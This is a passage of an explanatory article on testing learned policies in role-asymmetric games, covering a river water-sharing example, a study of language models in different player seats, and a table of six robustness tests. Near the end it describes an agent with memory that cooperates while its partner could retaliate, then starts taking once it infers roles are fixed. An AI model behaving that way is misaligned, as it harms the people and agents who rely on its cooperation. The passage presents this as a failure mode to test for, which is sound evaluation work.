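In the river example, such a mediator could send a copy downstream for taking too much water. The upstream copy might then share the water only to keep its farm, and would have no reason to keep sharing without the mediator. A builder who plans to remove the mediator after training should therefore also test the policy without it.

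### Language models in different seats

A language model's results can depend on which player's seat it occupies. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four older open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. In one game, two players each choose Opera or Football and get a payoff only if their choices match. Seat A prefers Opera and seat B prefers Football. When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, whichever model sat in seat A. The models in seat B had correct information that Football gave them a higher payoff.

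The instructions also listed Opera first, so the models may have been choosing the first option instead of deferring to seat A. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by running the game with each option listed first, while keeping each seat's preference the same. If the pairs switched to Football whenever it came first, the order of the list would explain the result.

A second game, matching pennies, shows that a summary score can hide an advantage. One player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ, so each should choose unpredictably. Pairs of the three larger models chose the two options almost equally often, which gave them nearly perfect scores on a measure of distance from equilibrium. But they mostly alternated between the options, and seat A gained up to 64 points over 50 rounds. When the models reasoned step by step, seat B had the advantage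 in 11 of the 12 pairings.

### Six tests

A builder can check for these problems with a few tests. The first two take the least effort because they only require running the finished policy.

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| List the returns by role | A good average hides a role that does badly |
| Swap the roles and keep everything else fixed | The result depends on a copy's name, its training or the order of a list |
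| Change the role frequencies and retrain | The policy's choice depends on role weights that nobody intended |
| Retrain one copy alone on its own payoff | The other copies lose out as soon as one becomes selfish |
| Add unfamiliar partners | The policy treats only copies of itself well |
| Keep each agent in one role | Good behaviour depended on the chance of changing places |

In the first test, the builder should list returns by copy as well as by role. If copy A always farms upstream, the list by role looks the same as it would if roles were drawn fairly. Only the list by copy shows that copy B never gets the better farm.

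The third test matters most when the policy learns from one randomly drawn payoff per episode. Based on the earlier calculation, a builder would expect the policy to split if training draws the upstream payoff 40% or 60% of the time, and to take at 75%. The policy may also play a rarely drawn role badly because it has had too little practice, so the builder should check the quality of play in each role.

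Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results show why the fifth test is useful. The three larger models cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when they played copies of themselves or each other without reasoning first. When any of them played the smallest model, which nearly always defected, both players ended up defecting almost all the time. Defecting against a defector is a sensible defence in that game, but a builder who had tested one large model only against copies of itself would have expected cooperation from any pairing.

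The labels for the actions can affect cooperation as much as the partner does. When the experimenters replaced the labels Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square, the larger models' cooperation rates fell from nearly 100% to between 36% and 52%. A builder should repeat the test with neutral labels, especially if the deployed system won't see the words used in training.

### Two tests on the river game

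Suppose that training ends with an average payoff of 5.5. A policy that always takes has this average, but so does one that splits half the time and shares half the time. Listing the returns by role distinguishes them:

| Policy | Upstream average | Downstream average | Lowest downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Split or share with equal chances | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The second policy's payoffs vary from season to season, but 100 seasons would usually be enough to estimate the downstream average to within about 0.2. The lowest payoff is worth recording separately, because this policy is the mixture that met a floor of 4 only on average.

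In the retraining test, the program freezes one copy and trains the other on its own payoff, drawing a new fair lot each season. The retrained copy learns to take whenever it is upstream. The table shows both copies' expected payoffs.

| Original policy | Each copy before | Retrained copy | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Split | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Share | 5 | 7.5 | 3 |

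The take policy is the only one that passes, because a selfish copy has nothing left to gain, so passing this test is no evidence that a policy is fair. The test measures how much a fair policy depends on someone controlling every copy. If one builder controls both farms, the failures of split and share may not matter. If each farmer can retrain their own copy, a farmer who keeps the original share policy can expect 3 instead of 5. Retraining one copy also misses instabilities in some symmetric policies that break down only when several copies change together.

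### Keeping each agent in one role

The last test resembles the step in the harvesting studies where people were asked to choose again once they knew their position. A policy that splits will keep splitting if it has fixed weights and no memory of past seasons, and the same farmer will get 3 every season.

An agent that keeps learning from its own payoff after deployment will drift towards taking. An agent with a memory may change its behaviour even if its weights stay fixed. If it learned to split because the other copy could retaliate after they swapped places, it may split for several seasons and then start taking once it infers that the farms no longer change hands. A one-season test would miss this, so the builder should run the policy in a fixed role for at least as long as they expect to deploy it.
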